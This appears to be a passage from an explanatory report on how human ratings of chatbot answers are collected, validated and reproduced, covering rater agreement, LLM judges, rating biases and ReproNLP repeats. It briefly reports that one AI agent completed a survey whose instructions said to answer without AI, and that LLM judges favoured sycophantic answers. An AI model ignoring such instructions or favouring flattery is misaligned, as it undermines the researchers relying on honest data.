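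HealthBench reports agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%, depending on the type of criterion, although all raters gave the same mark in 77.5% of cases. The reported agreement is probably lower because the measure gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, and physicians agreed less often on "not met", which was rarer.

### Should raters have to agree?

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that much of the disagreement between raters is legitimate, because a text can be ambiguous or several labels can be correct. Many researchers nevertheless treat disagreement as a fault to remove. Plank prefers the word "variation", since "disagreement" implies that the raters can't all be right, and reserves "error" for things like lapses of attention. She urges researchers to publish each rater's labels, even if only for part of the data.

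Fleisig and colleagues add that a rater whose ratings are far from the average isn't necessarily biased. If a text is about a community that only one rater belongs to, that rater may understand it best.

Pressure to agree can also distort what a study measures. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, concluded from their experiments that some causes of disagreement about language can't be eliminated. They warn that researchers who focus only on reducing disagreement may reward text that sounds less human. The pharmacy could get almost perfect agreement on clarity by defining a clear answer as one whose sentences all have twelve words or fewer. Its raters would then only have to count words, and a chatbot that wrote in choppy fragments would get the top score for clarity.

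These arguments are much weaker for questions of fact. Whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for someone on warfarin doesn't depend on the rater's background, and it is wrong to score an answer as if it did. Fleisig and colleagues accept that some tasks need experts, and say it would be unreasonable to have people without medical training label data that requires medical knowledge. But mistaken experts can outvote correct ones, so the pharmacy should settle factual disputes by checking the evidence.

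Safety rules also need a single standard so that chatbots can be compared. In the VERA-MH study of conversations about suicide, clinicians had to check whether a chatbot had provided a specific 24-hour crisis service. If each clinician had applied a personal version of that rule, one chatbot could have seemed safer than another only because its raters were more lenient. People could reasonably argue for a looser rule, but they should do so when the organisers are writing it.

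Fleisig and colleagues distinguish between *prescriptive* and *descriptive* labelling. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply the organisers' rules, so disagreement suggests a problem with the rules or the raters. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own opinions, and disagreement is part of the result. The pharmacy could treat accuracy as prescriptive and helpfulness as descriptive. It should decide this before scoring starts, because afterwards it would be tempting to call any awkward disagreement a matter of opinion.

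### Four ways to handle a split

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 language-technology conference papers in which people judged long texts written by language models. Only about 30% of the papers described how the researchers resolved disagreements between raters. The most common methods were majority vote (38%), averaging (24%) and reaching a consensus (17%).

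The choice can decide whether an answer passes. Suppose the pharmacy accepts answers that score at least 4 for accuracy, and the clinicians have given the warfarin answer 5, 5 and 3:

| Method | Result | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5 | Yes |
| Average | 4.33 | Yes |
| Discussion | Probably 3 | No |
| Full spread | 5, 5, 3 | Needs a further rule |

Majority vote works well if errors are rare and independent, since two careless raters will rarely make the same mistake on the same answer. In this case, it discards the only correct score. Majority vote can also override the views of demographic groups. When Oesterling and colleagues compared the majority's labels with those of different age, education and ethnic groups, most groups had identifiable reasons for labeling some conversations unsafe when the majority labeled them safe.

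Averaging the scores gives the pharmacist some influence, but the result is misleading because readers would take 4.33 to mean a harmless slip, which none of the clinicians found.

Discussion is the only method of the four that can bring in new information, but it is slower and works less well for matters of opinion. If the clinicians discussed whether patients should phone the clinic before taking paracetamol, the most senior or most stubborn might get their way, and the final score would hide their disagreement.

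Reporting the full spread keeps all the information but doesn't produce a decision. The pharmacy could add a rule to discuss any answer that even one rater scores 3 or below for accuracy. This would lead to some unnecessary meetings, but it would flag the warfarin answer. For helpfulness, the pharmacy could just publish the spread.

### Checking an LLM judge against noisy ratings

Before replacing raters with an LLM judge, researchers usually check whether the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. A poor judge can pass this test if the human ratings are noisy.

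Suppose three clinicians mark answers as safe or unsafe, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree on 68% of answers, because they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. The majority of the three is right about 90% of the time. An LLM judge that is right only 75% of the time, again with independent errors, would match that majority on 70% of answers. The judge would seem to agree with the clinicians more than they agree with one another, although it is less accurate than any of them. A fairer test would compare the judge with a fourth such clinician, who would match the same majority on 74% of answers.

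Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, found a similar illusion in real data. In one test, five people and the model Claude 3 Sonnet decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha:

| Items | Share of items | Between people | Model and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
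| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

When all five people chose the same label, the model's label differed from theirs 11% of the time. The model seems to do as well as a person overall because of the contested items, where people agreed so little that almost any judge would compare well with them. If two people disagree on a yes/no question, for example, even a random answer will match one of them.

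The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the 1.00 is true by definition and a sixth person would also sometimes disagree with the other five. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing models with a person whose label wasn't used to sort the texts. In the more reliable of the studies it covers, 13 models' average agreement with that person was about 0.89 when two other people agreed and 0.66 when they didn't. The paper concludes that much of the disagreement between models and people comes from unclear texts or instructions rather than faults in the models. Both papers support reporting results for clear and contested items separately, since a mismatch on a contested item may mean little but deserves a closer look if people found the item easy.

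Overall agreement can also hide a judge's scoring habits. When the model Mistral Large 2 rated the relevance of news summaries from 1 to 5, its agreement with the median human score was 0.38, nearly the same as the 0.40 between people. On the 14% of summaries that all three experts had scored identically, it was only 0.43. For coherence, the same model never gave a 1 and rarely gave a 5, although the experts' median score was 5 for about a quarter of the summaries. These models are old, and newer ones may judge better, but noisy human scores would still make them look better than they are in the same way.

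In HealthBench, OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. But the overall figure mixes easy cases with cases on which the physicians disagreed, so it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 judges as well as a physician. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting the two kinds of case separately.

Making raters pick one option can also misrepresent how far they agree. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied items for which a rater may find more than one option reasonable. For example, the hospital doctor and an LLM judge might both think that the advice to talk to a pharmacist before using paracetamol for more than a few days could be marked "yes" or "no" on the checklist's question about a warning. If they have to pick one, the doctor may choose "no" to be safe and the judge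 "yes", so they seem to disagree although they see the answer in the same way. Another judge might find only "no" reasonable, and its mark would match the doctor's even though their views differ.

Guerdan and colleagues therefore let raters select every option they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, judges chosen using the usual single-option ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the new method. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), also used simulations to test how many ratings each item needs. With one rating per item, the decision to allow or block an answer differed from the whole rater population's decision 30% of the time. The simulated raters were often deeply divided, so the rate could be much lower in a study with clear questions. Collecting three ratings per item instead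 of one helped more than any other change, though adding a "maybe" option for items with more than one reasonable mark worked about as well with only one rating per item.

If the pharmacy wants an LLM judge to take over some of the scoring, it could first collect the answers that all three clinicians independently gave the same mark. It should then read each one that the judge marked differently, because either the judge made a mistake or all three clinicians missed something.

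## Errors that raters share and agreement cannot show

Agreement coefficients can't detect a mistake that all the raters make. The intraclass correlation (ICC), for example, separates only the variance due to the answers from the variance due to the raters. If every rater likes long answers, they all give those answers extra points, and the ICC counts the effect of length as a real difference between answers. Suppose quality accounts for 50% of the variance in one rater's scores, a shared preference for length for 30%, and individual preferences and random error for 20%, and that longer answers are no better on average. The ICC is then 0.80 for one rater and 0.95 for the mean of five. But the share of variance that comes from quality rises only from 50% to 60% when five raters' scores are averaged, and even with a thousand raters it would stay below 63%.

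To find errors that raters share, researchers therefore have to change the suspected cause while keeping the quality of the answer the same, or compare the scores with evidence other than scores. They can't find these errors by comparing raters with one another.

### Knowing or guessing the source

People judge a model partly by what they expect of it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested this with 162 crowd workers in the United States. Each worker used one of six models from the GPT and Claude families, after reading a page that described either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Someone might use GPT-3.5 while believing it was GPT-5. With the model's help, the workers created an image, wrote to an employer about a job and invented funny acronyms. They rated the model before and after these tasks. The average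 ratings before use were:

| Description of the model | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Too flattering | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Too modest | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gaps between the top and bottom rows are 0.43 and 0.66 standard deviations. After the tasks, the gaps were smaller but still present. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, and the description made no significant difference to it.

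The title claims more than the experiment shows, which is good evidence that a description can still affect ratings after people have used a model, but not that it matters more than performance. The two effect sizes come from before anyone had used the model, when people had only the description to go on. Morabito and colleagues also found that the quality of people's work didn't predict how their ratings *changed*, but someone who expects a strong model and gets one has no reason to change the rating, however good the work is. The quality scores, which GPT-5 assigned, were also noisy. They correlated with human scores at only about 0.3, about the same as the human raters' agreement with one another.

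The usual remedy is blinding. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* (Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues, 2026), five specialists rated five chatbots' answers about bone stress injuries. The researchers blinded the specialists thoroughly by removing the chatbots' names, giving all the answers the same format, and cutting each chatbot's characteristic opening and closing phrases. They also left out the reference lists, but this meant the specialists had to score trust without seeing whether an answer cited any sources.

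Blinding can't hide how a model writes. Even after this clean-up, Claude's answers had a median clarity score of 3, while the other four chatbots' answers had a median of 4. A specialist who used Claude every day might well have recognised its answers. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instructs raters not to try to identify the systems or let a guess influence their scores, but people can't easily ignore something they have recognised.

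After the last score, the pharmacy can test its blinding by asking each clinician to guess which of two chatbots wrote each of 40 answers. A clinician guessing at random would get 30 or more right only about once in a thousand tries. Recognising a chatbot doesn't necessarily bias the scores, so the pharmacy could measure any bias in a pilot by showing two groups of raters the same answers, with the chatbots' names swapped for one group. It would tell everyone about the swap afterwards.

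### Length, fluency and confidence

Checking facts takes more effort than noticing that an answer is long, well written or confidently worded, so raters in a hurry may rely on these qualities instead.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how an answer's tone affects the errors raters find. The researchers instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, had crowd workers mark the errors, and marked a subset of the answers themselves as a standard for comparison. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the answer sounded confident. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

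The level of agreement gave little sign of this. In an earlier part of the study, agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues considered good. Raters had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid £0.60 per pair of answers and earned a median of over £13 an hour. This implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

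The study also found a *halo effect*, in which an overall impression influences judgements of separate qualities. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes swapped in an answer to a different question. Raters scored it lower than the neighbouring answer more than 97% of the time, but they also marked it as less factual, even though answering a different question doesn't make an answer false. Attentive raters can therefore still give accuracy marks that partly reflect other qualities.

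Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested length and fluency together with accuracy. GPT-4 wrote twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. The versions were about 50 or 100 words long, and most contained deliberate factual or language errors. Raters compared them in pairs, and the researchers calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Those ratings imply the following preferences, with ties counted as half:

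| Preference | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct long answer over a long one with major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Correct short answer over a long one with major factual errors | 42% | 69% |
| Correct long answer with bad grammar over a fluent one with major factual errors | 49% | 78% |

The crowd workers preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one. The experts did much better, but they judged only 200 pairs, so their figures are rough.

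Two LLM judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1, also compared the answers. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.51, while no other pair of judges exceeded 0.14. Yet both rated a 100-word answer with several minor factual errors above a correct 50-word one. These models are old, but the example shows that the raters who agree most can share a fault.

Several recent studies use people as the standard for measuring bias in LLM judges. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), LLM judges preferred sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time, and people about 50%. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five LLM judges almost always chose the version of an answer with headings and bullet points, a preference that human readers didn't share. That human check had only 30 pairs and very few raters. Another volunteer chose "Response 1" every time. Because the researchers had shuffled the positions, a careless rater like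 this one would seem to have no preference about formatting.

Using people as the standard for model judges can hide a bias that both share. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people who judged the relevance of answers in Hindi preferred the longer one 85.6% of the time. Across the study, GPT-4o-mini favoured length by 11.3 points more than people did, and Phi-4-mini by 2.0 points less. A model with no gap would favour long answers as much as people do, whether or not the length was useful.

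Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities may not be enough. When Wu and Aji had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, GPT-4 became much better at penalising factual errors, but the crowd workers didn't improve significantly. Adjusting the scores for length is risky, since an answer may be longer because it includes the warning about paracetamol. The pharmacy could instead pad some correct answers with harmless general advice and randomly choose which clinicians see the padded version. If the padding raises accuracy scores, the clinicians need a stricter procedure, such as checking each claim before scoring.

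### Order and fatigue

A score can also depend on what the rater has just read. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one rater noticed a *contrast effect*: after several highly subjective texts, the next one seemed more objective and got a lower subjectivity score. *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?* (2026) cites research that found the opposite tendency, with people's successive answers on a questionnaire resembling each other. It also cites evidence that people give higher overall scores when they rate the whole before the details. A rating guide should therefore fix the order of its items, so that every answer is rated the same way.

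Tired raters may become worse at telling good work from bad without becoming harsher. The statistical model in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) allows for this, and for raters who get better at it as they warm up. It also estimates how much the quality of one item affects the rater's severity on the next.

*Contrastive ESA* (2026) had raters judge several translations on one screen. It found some evidence that a translation's position and neighbours affected its score, but the practical effect on the evaluation was negligible.

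Randomising the order is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort. Suppose all three clinicians read the answers in the same order, with the second chatbot's answer to each question always following the first's. If a dangerous answer makes the next one seem half a point better, all three clinicians give the second chatbot an undeserved half point, and their agreement stays high. If each clinician reads the answers in a different random order, the half points go to different answers. Agreement falls slightly, but the comparison between the chatbots becomes fair on average.

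Randomising spreads tired raters' less careful scores over different answers but doesn't make the raters more careful, so the pharmacy should also keep sessions short. For pairwise comparisons, it should show each pair in both orders, as Wu and Aji did. Their experts tended to favour the second answer, while both LLM judges favoured the first.

### Raters who know less than the model

The gap between crowd workers and experts in Wu and Aji's study is striking because the questions were meant for the general public and the experts weren't specialists in the subjects. Wu and Aji chose them for their English, and each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country.

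A model's answer is sometimes right when a specialist's is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and solutions, and the researchers marked the systems' final answers against those solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several problems wrong, but when the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected these mistakes, Astra's answers to all of those problems were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Markers using the original solutions would have agreed with one another that these correct answers were wrong.

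Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found many more such cases. Physicists reviewed 308 errors across six physics benchmarks and attributed 194 to a faulty question or reference solution, 95 to the marking and only 19 to the model. On one benchmark, an automatic marker gave no credit for a formula algebraically identical to the reference solution.

On four of the six benchmarks, however, the physicists checked only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they removed 86 of the 202 questions as faulty, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. If the model had scored zero on those 86 questions, removing them would by itself have raised its score to about 82%. The questions may well have deserved removal. But a faulty question would have stayed in if the model's answer happened to match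 the wrong solution, so the new score could be somewhat too high. A fairer audit would also check a random sample of the answers marked correct.

The pharmacy's two doctors could likewise mark a correct warning about paracetamol as false. To prevent this, the pharmacy could require anyone who marks a statement as false to name a source. It could also have someone else check some of the statements that all three raters marked as true.

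### Raters who ask a language model

Crowd workers may also use a chatbot to do their work. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran an online survey about drones in July and August 2025. Using records of copying and pasting and respondents' own reports, they estimated that 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used a language model for written answers, with about 50 people in each group. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed language-model use.

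These estimates are for written answers and may not hold for ratings. Xu and Malkin's method would miss a rater who copied a chatbot's score, because clicking on a 4 doesn't require pasting anything. But clicking is so easy that a lazy rater may not bother to ask a chatbot. Only 67% of suspected chatbot users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of other people, although all the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. The researchers suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written questions and clicked carelessly through the rest.

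If several raters consult the same model, their agreement may rise without their ratings becoming more accurate. The scores could also favour machine-written answers. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a language model scored feedback written by a language model higher than human raters did, and feedback written by teaching assistants lower. A study comparing a chatbot with pharmacists could therefore favour the chatbot because the raters had consulted another chatbot.

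Openly giving raters a model's suggestions is risky too. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers labelled themes in quotes from community discussions, and some of them saw labels suggested by a language model. These workers were no faster, but they were more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. Testing the model against these labels significantly raised its measured performance. If the pharmacy wants to test an LLM judge, its clinicians should therefore record their own scores before they see the judge's.

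No simple precaution is reliable. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, the number of suspected users fell from 4 out of 50 to none, a difference that could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use, but 29% of the responses were still of very low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. In February 2026 the researchers also tested AI agents that can complete a survey on their own. When the survey's instructions were to answer without AI, Claude's agent refused in all 30 attempts and Gemini's never completed it, but Perplexity's completed it in 7 out of 30. Prevention is easier for the pharmacy because it knows its three clinicians. It can have them score the answers in a supervised session, with reference books allowed but not chatbots.

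### Testing the scores against something else

Researchers can test whether scores are valid in several ways, and each has gaps:

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | How many known errors raters catch | Kinds of error that nobody thought of planting |
| Answers of known quality | Whether better answers get higher scores | Reliance on length or another sign that goes with quality |
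| Checks against sources | Whether statements marked as true are true | Omissions, and errors in the sources |
| Comparison with outcomes | Whether high-scoring answers help people | Rare harms, and outcomes with other causes |

Planted errors should be as subtle as real ones. Wu and Aji's examples of major errors include advice to treat stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day, and a made-up combination of flute-playing and yoga. A clinician who catches such mistakes could still miss the interaction between paracetamol and warfarin. The test also needs enough errors, because a clinician who catches eight out of ten could have a true detection rate from 44% to 97%. It should also include some correct answers, since someone who marks everything as wrong will catch every planted error.

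For *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers created answers at several levels of quality. Raters preferred the better answer 66.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But the better answers also tended to be much longer, so a rater who looked only at length could have done well. The pharmacy could avoid this problem by making its better and worse answers equally long.

Checking statements against sources is the most direct test of accuracy, but it does little to show whether an answer is complete. The second chatbot's answer about warfarin would pass, even though it leaves out the warning. The sources can also be wrong, as the physicists' solutions were.

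The pharmacy could compare scores with outcomes by giving patients different answers about warfarin and asking what they would take for a sore knee over the next month. If patients who read a top-scoring answer plan to take paracetamol every day without telling anyone, the clinicians have missed a problem with the answer. This test also shows whether patients understand the answer, which clinicians can't reliably judge. But people don't always do what they plan, and serious harm may be too rare to appear in a small study. If a bad answer caused a dangerous bleed in one patient out of 500, there would be a 92% chance of no such bleeds in a trial of forty patients.

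## What studies leave out, and what happens when others repeat them

Readers can judge a set of ratings only if the paper explains how the researchers collected them. Three reviews have measured how often papers do this. Tam and colleagues examined 142 health studies from PubMed, published up to February 2024. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, searched four databases and Google Scholar for work published up to July 2025. They kept 71 studies, 70 of which tested ChatGPT. By "reliability" they mean whether people can trust a chatbot's answers, not whether raters' scores are consistent. Some studies appear in both of these reviews, so adding the totals would count those studies twice.

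Mei and colleagues examined 284 language-technology papers from six conferences in 2024 and 2025. Five readers divided the papers among themselves and noted which of 20 details each paper reported.

### The details that papers omit

More than half of the 284 papers reported seven or fewer of the 20 details. Only five papers reported more than 13, although Mei and colleagues think most studies should report 15 or 16. The readers counted any mention of a detail, however vague. The table shows some of the results.

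| Detail | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Dimensions that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of texts rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Code or a picture of the rating form | 28% |
| Any procedure to ensure good ratings, such as training or a pilot | 22% |
| Number of texts used to measure agreement | 17% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
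| Power analysis | 0% |

Almost every paper names its dimensions, but readers can learn little from a name without the rating instructions. In the health studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, "usefulness" sometimes meant relevance, sometimes completeness and sometimes clarity. The second chatbot's answer about warfarin, which is correct but leaves out the warning about regular paracetamol, could score high for usefulness in one study and low in another. Five of the 71 studies didn't define their dimensions. Tam and colleagues write that only "a limited number" of studies reported the rating guide, but they don't give the number.

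Only 12 of the 71 studies rated whether answers could cause harm, and only one rated whether they gave appropriate warnings.

The five-point scale was the most common format in these studies, but only 24 of them clearly used one. Some of the 14 studies that combined several methods also used one. Another 23 used scoring criteria the researchers wrote themselves. Readers therefore may not be able to compare scores even from two studies of the same chatbot.

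Of the 71 studies, 47 had panels of five raters or fewer, and 22 had only one or two raters. Tam and colleagues found the smallest panels, with a median of two raters, in studies of systems that help doctors make decisions about patients. They suggest that qualified raters for this work are scarce and expensive.

Most health papers don't describe how the raters worked. Tam and colleagues reviewed 142 studies and couldn't tell whether the raters had received adequate training. Forty-one studies blinded their raters, 20 didn't, and 80 (56%) gave no information, which leaves one study unaccounted for. Only five studies used Cohen's kappa and three used the intraclass correlation (ICC), while 17 used t-tests.

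### How accurate are the reviews?

In their review, Tam and colleagues left out preprints and anything not in English. Yang and colleagues counted raters and rating formats in theirs, but not training, blinding or agreement. One of them extracted the data and another checked it, and they had to use their own judgement when a study's definitions were unclear.

Mei and colleagues report two conflicting sets of figures for how well their readers agreed. In the methods section, the readers matched the lead authors on 81% of yes/no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. The paper also includes a sample paragraph for other authors to copy, which describes the same study but gives the figures as 73% and 0.54. For multiple-choice questions, the kappas are 0.52 and 0.46 in the methods section, labelled "fair", and 0.25 to 0.3 in the sample paragraph, labelled "moderate". On the usual scale by Landis and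 Koch, those labels should be swapped. The sample paragraph may come from an earlier draft or an earlier round of practice.

Both versions are based on only five papers, and one person read most of the others alone, so the percentages in the table could be several points off. But such errors can't explain the main result, a median score of 7 out of 20. If the readers had got a random fifth of their marks wrong, a paper that reported 15 of the 20 details would still have scored 13 on average.

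### What readers can infer from a missing detail

A missing detail doesn't prove that the researchers skipped the step. They may have trained their raters but left this out of the paper to save space. Some steps also don't apply to every study. Tam and colleagues define blinding as hiding whether a person or a model wrote the answer, so it doesn't apply to a study that tested only one chatbot's answers. Mei and colleagues' readers coded both missing and irrelevant details as "No or N/A".

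None of the 284 papers mentions a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many texts a study needs. Researchers who had done one would have little reason not to report it, so probably hardly anyone did.

Arithmetic can sometimes reveal errors or details that a study left out. If one rater scores 20 answers in whole numbers, the mean must be a multiple of 0.05. A reported mean of 4.37 therefore points to a mistake, missing scores or additional raters.

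When a paper doesn't report a step, readers can also ask whether the result would hold if the researchers had skipped it. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, flattering and modest descriptions of a model led to usefulness ratings a quarter of a point apart before anyone had used it. If a paper doesn't mention blinding, the raters' expectations could therefore account for a chatbot's entire lead of 0.2 points, but they are much less likely to explain a lead of 1.5 points.

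### Why repeating an evaluation is hard

The best test of a set of ratings is to have other people rate the same texts in the same way. Most papers don't give nearly enough detail for this. In 2023, Anya Belz and a large group of colleagues tried to find past evaluations that they could repeat. The title of their paper lists the problems they found: "Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws".

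Belz also co-organises ReproNLP, a project in which research groups repeat published evaluations with new raters. At first the organisers tried to clear up every uncertainty about how the original researchers had worked. They later decided this was infeasible and argued that a good evaluation should be robust to small changes. Now, when a detail is unclear, a group repeating the study proposes a solution, and the organisers make sure all groups repeating that study use the same one.

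*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes eight repeats of six experiments. Each covered one dimension and one set of English texts. The original authors had agreed to take part and had provided very detailed information, so these experiments were easier to repeat than most.

### How closely the scores matched

The organisers measured how much scores differed between the original and the repeats using a *coefficient of variation*, which expresses the spread of the scores as a percentage of their mean. For one original and one repeat, it is almost exactly the difference between the two scores divided by their average, after shifting the scale to start at zero. One system in the readability experiment scored 4.71 in the original and 3.85 in the repeat, on a scale from 1 to 5. On a scale starting at zero, these scores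 become 3.71 and 2.85. Their difference is 0.86 and their average is 3.28, so the coefficient is 26%.

Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10 good, values from 10 to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor. They also checked whether each pair of systems ranked in the same order.

| What raters judged | Raters in the original and each repeat | Average coefficient | Pairs in the same order |
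|---|---|---|---|
| Which summaries are most and least informative | 7, 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Which of two paraphrases is closer in meaning to the original | unknown, 120, 120 | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 5, 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| How well a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning | 6, 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Which of two summaries is better overall | 4, 4, 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
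| Whether a definition contains errors | 2, 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

In the readability experiment, the new raters scored all three sources 0.57 to 0.94 points lower but ranked them in the same order. If a publisher required an average of at least 4, all three sources would pass in the original experiment, but only the questions written by people would pass in the repeat.

The repeat of the experiment on definitions matched the original less closely. Two raters, who could look things up online, decided whether definitions of scientific terms contained errors. In the original, both raters found an error in 16% of one system's definitions, 33% of another's and 67% of the third's. In the repeat, the respective figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. The first system's clear advantage had disappeared, leaving little reason to prefer any of the three.

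Agreement within each study did not reveal this, because two raters can agree with each other fairly well and still apply a different standard from the next two. The researchers also reported how often at least one rater found an error, which lets us calculate that the original pair gave the same verdict on about 80% of definitions and the new pair on about 76%.

The original paper on the rewritten-sentences experiment presented its scores only as a bar chart, so the team that repeated the experiment had to estimate them by counting pixels. One system fell from the highest score in the original, 90 out of 100, to the lowest in the repeat, 46. Four of the other five systems scored between 85 and 87 in the original, so changes in their order mean little, but a 44-point fall is too large to dismiss in the same way.

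The apparent contradiction about the two summaries is much weaker. Raters ranked the better summary 1 and the other 2. The system that won the original study had an average rank 0.19 better than its rival's. It led by 0.06 in one repeat and trailed by 0.03 in the other. With only about 30 pairs of summaries, gaps as small as those in the repeats could easily be due to chance, so the two systems are hard to tell apart.

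### Asking language models to break the tie

When a repeat study contradicts the original, the scores alone don't show which is closer to the truth. Huidrom and Belz (2025) tried using language models as a tiebreaker in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*. They took three earlier experiments in which one repeat had confirmed the original and another had contradicted it, and gave panels of language models almost the same instructions as the human raters.

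In all three cases, the panels agreed with the original and the repeat that confirmed it. In one experiment, on how informative meeting summaries were, the scores from the contradicting repeat had a correlation of about zero with every other set, while the other sets all had correlations of 0.89 or more with one another. Huidrom and Belz conclude that the contradicting repeat is probably the outlier. Belz and colleagues add that this wouldn't mean its organisers had been careless, because they may have recruited unusual raters.

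The models' support is weaker evidence than it seems. The nine panels for the meeting summaries were different combinations of only six models, so their agreement doesn't count as nine independent results. Models that share a bias with people would also agree with the human raters who had that bias and disagree with any who had overcome it.

In 2025, the organisers used this check on the three experiments with contradictory results. For the definitions, two models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the three systems' definitions, the same order as in the original. This is some evidence for the original, although the two models agreed with each other on only about 68% of definitions, less often than either pair of people. For the two summaries, the models' results also agreed with the original, but the gap in average rank was only 0.02. Belz and colleagues count this case as settled, which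 is too generous. For the rewritten sentences, the models' scores were closer to the repeat's but their ranking was slightly closer to the original's, so the check did not show which result was right.

### Which evaluations repeat well

From 2023 to 2025, ReproNLP covered 26 dimensions from published evaluations. By the organisers' thresholds, the scores matched well for eight, moderately for 13 and poorly for five.

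Evaluations with more raters tended to repeat better. Of the 14 dimensions with at least seven raters, only one had a coefficient above 23. Evaluations that gave raters simpler choices also tended to repeat well. Seven of the eight dimensions with the lowest coefficients in the organisers' comparison had three rating options or fewer. The average coefficient was 16 when raters compared texts and 23 when they scored each text separately.

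These patterns don't show the effect of changing only one of these features. For example, studies with many raters often use crowd workers, who usually get simple tasks. Comparisons also have a built-in advantage, because severe raters can lower every score on a five-point scale, as in the readability experiment, but can't make every system lose.

The coefficient also exaggerates differences between small numbers. The two worst results, 85 and 150, came from experiments in which raters counted things, such as facts that contradicted the source. If raters find an average of one error per text in the original experiment and two in the repeat, the coefficient is about 66. If they find ten and then eleven, it is under 10, although the difference is one error in both cases. A pharmacy that counts dangerous statements should therefore compare the counts themselves, because such statements should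 be rare.

### Reporting sheets

*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) presents the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a detailed form for reporting human ratings. It has just over 60 questions, 21 of which are answered again for each dimension being rated. Researchers record how many raters took part, how they recruited and paid them, what training and practice they gave them, and whether any raters were experts, acquaintances or the researchers themselves. They also include the exact definition and question that raters saw, and report how well raters agreed with each other and with their own repeated scores.

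The sheet has no separate question about blinding or the anchors for each rating option. Authors can report both under the question about what raters could see while they worked. The 20 details that Mei and colleagues looked for are a shorter alternative, but they don't include blinding either.

Health researchers have had less guidance. In 2024, Tam and colleagues looked at four reporting guidelines for medical AI and found that none dealt with human ratings of language models. Two newer guidelines are more relevant: CHART, for studies of chatbots that give health advice, and TRIPOD-LLM, for studies of language models in health care more generally. The pharmacy could follow whichever one its journal requires and attach a completed datasheet with details about its raters.

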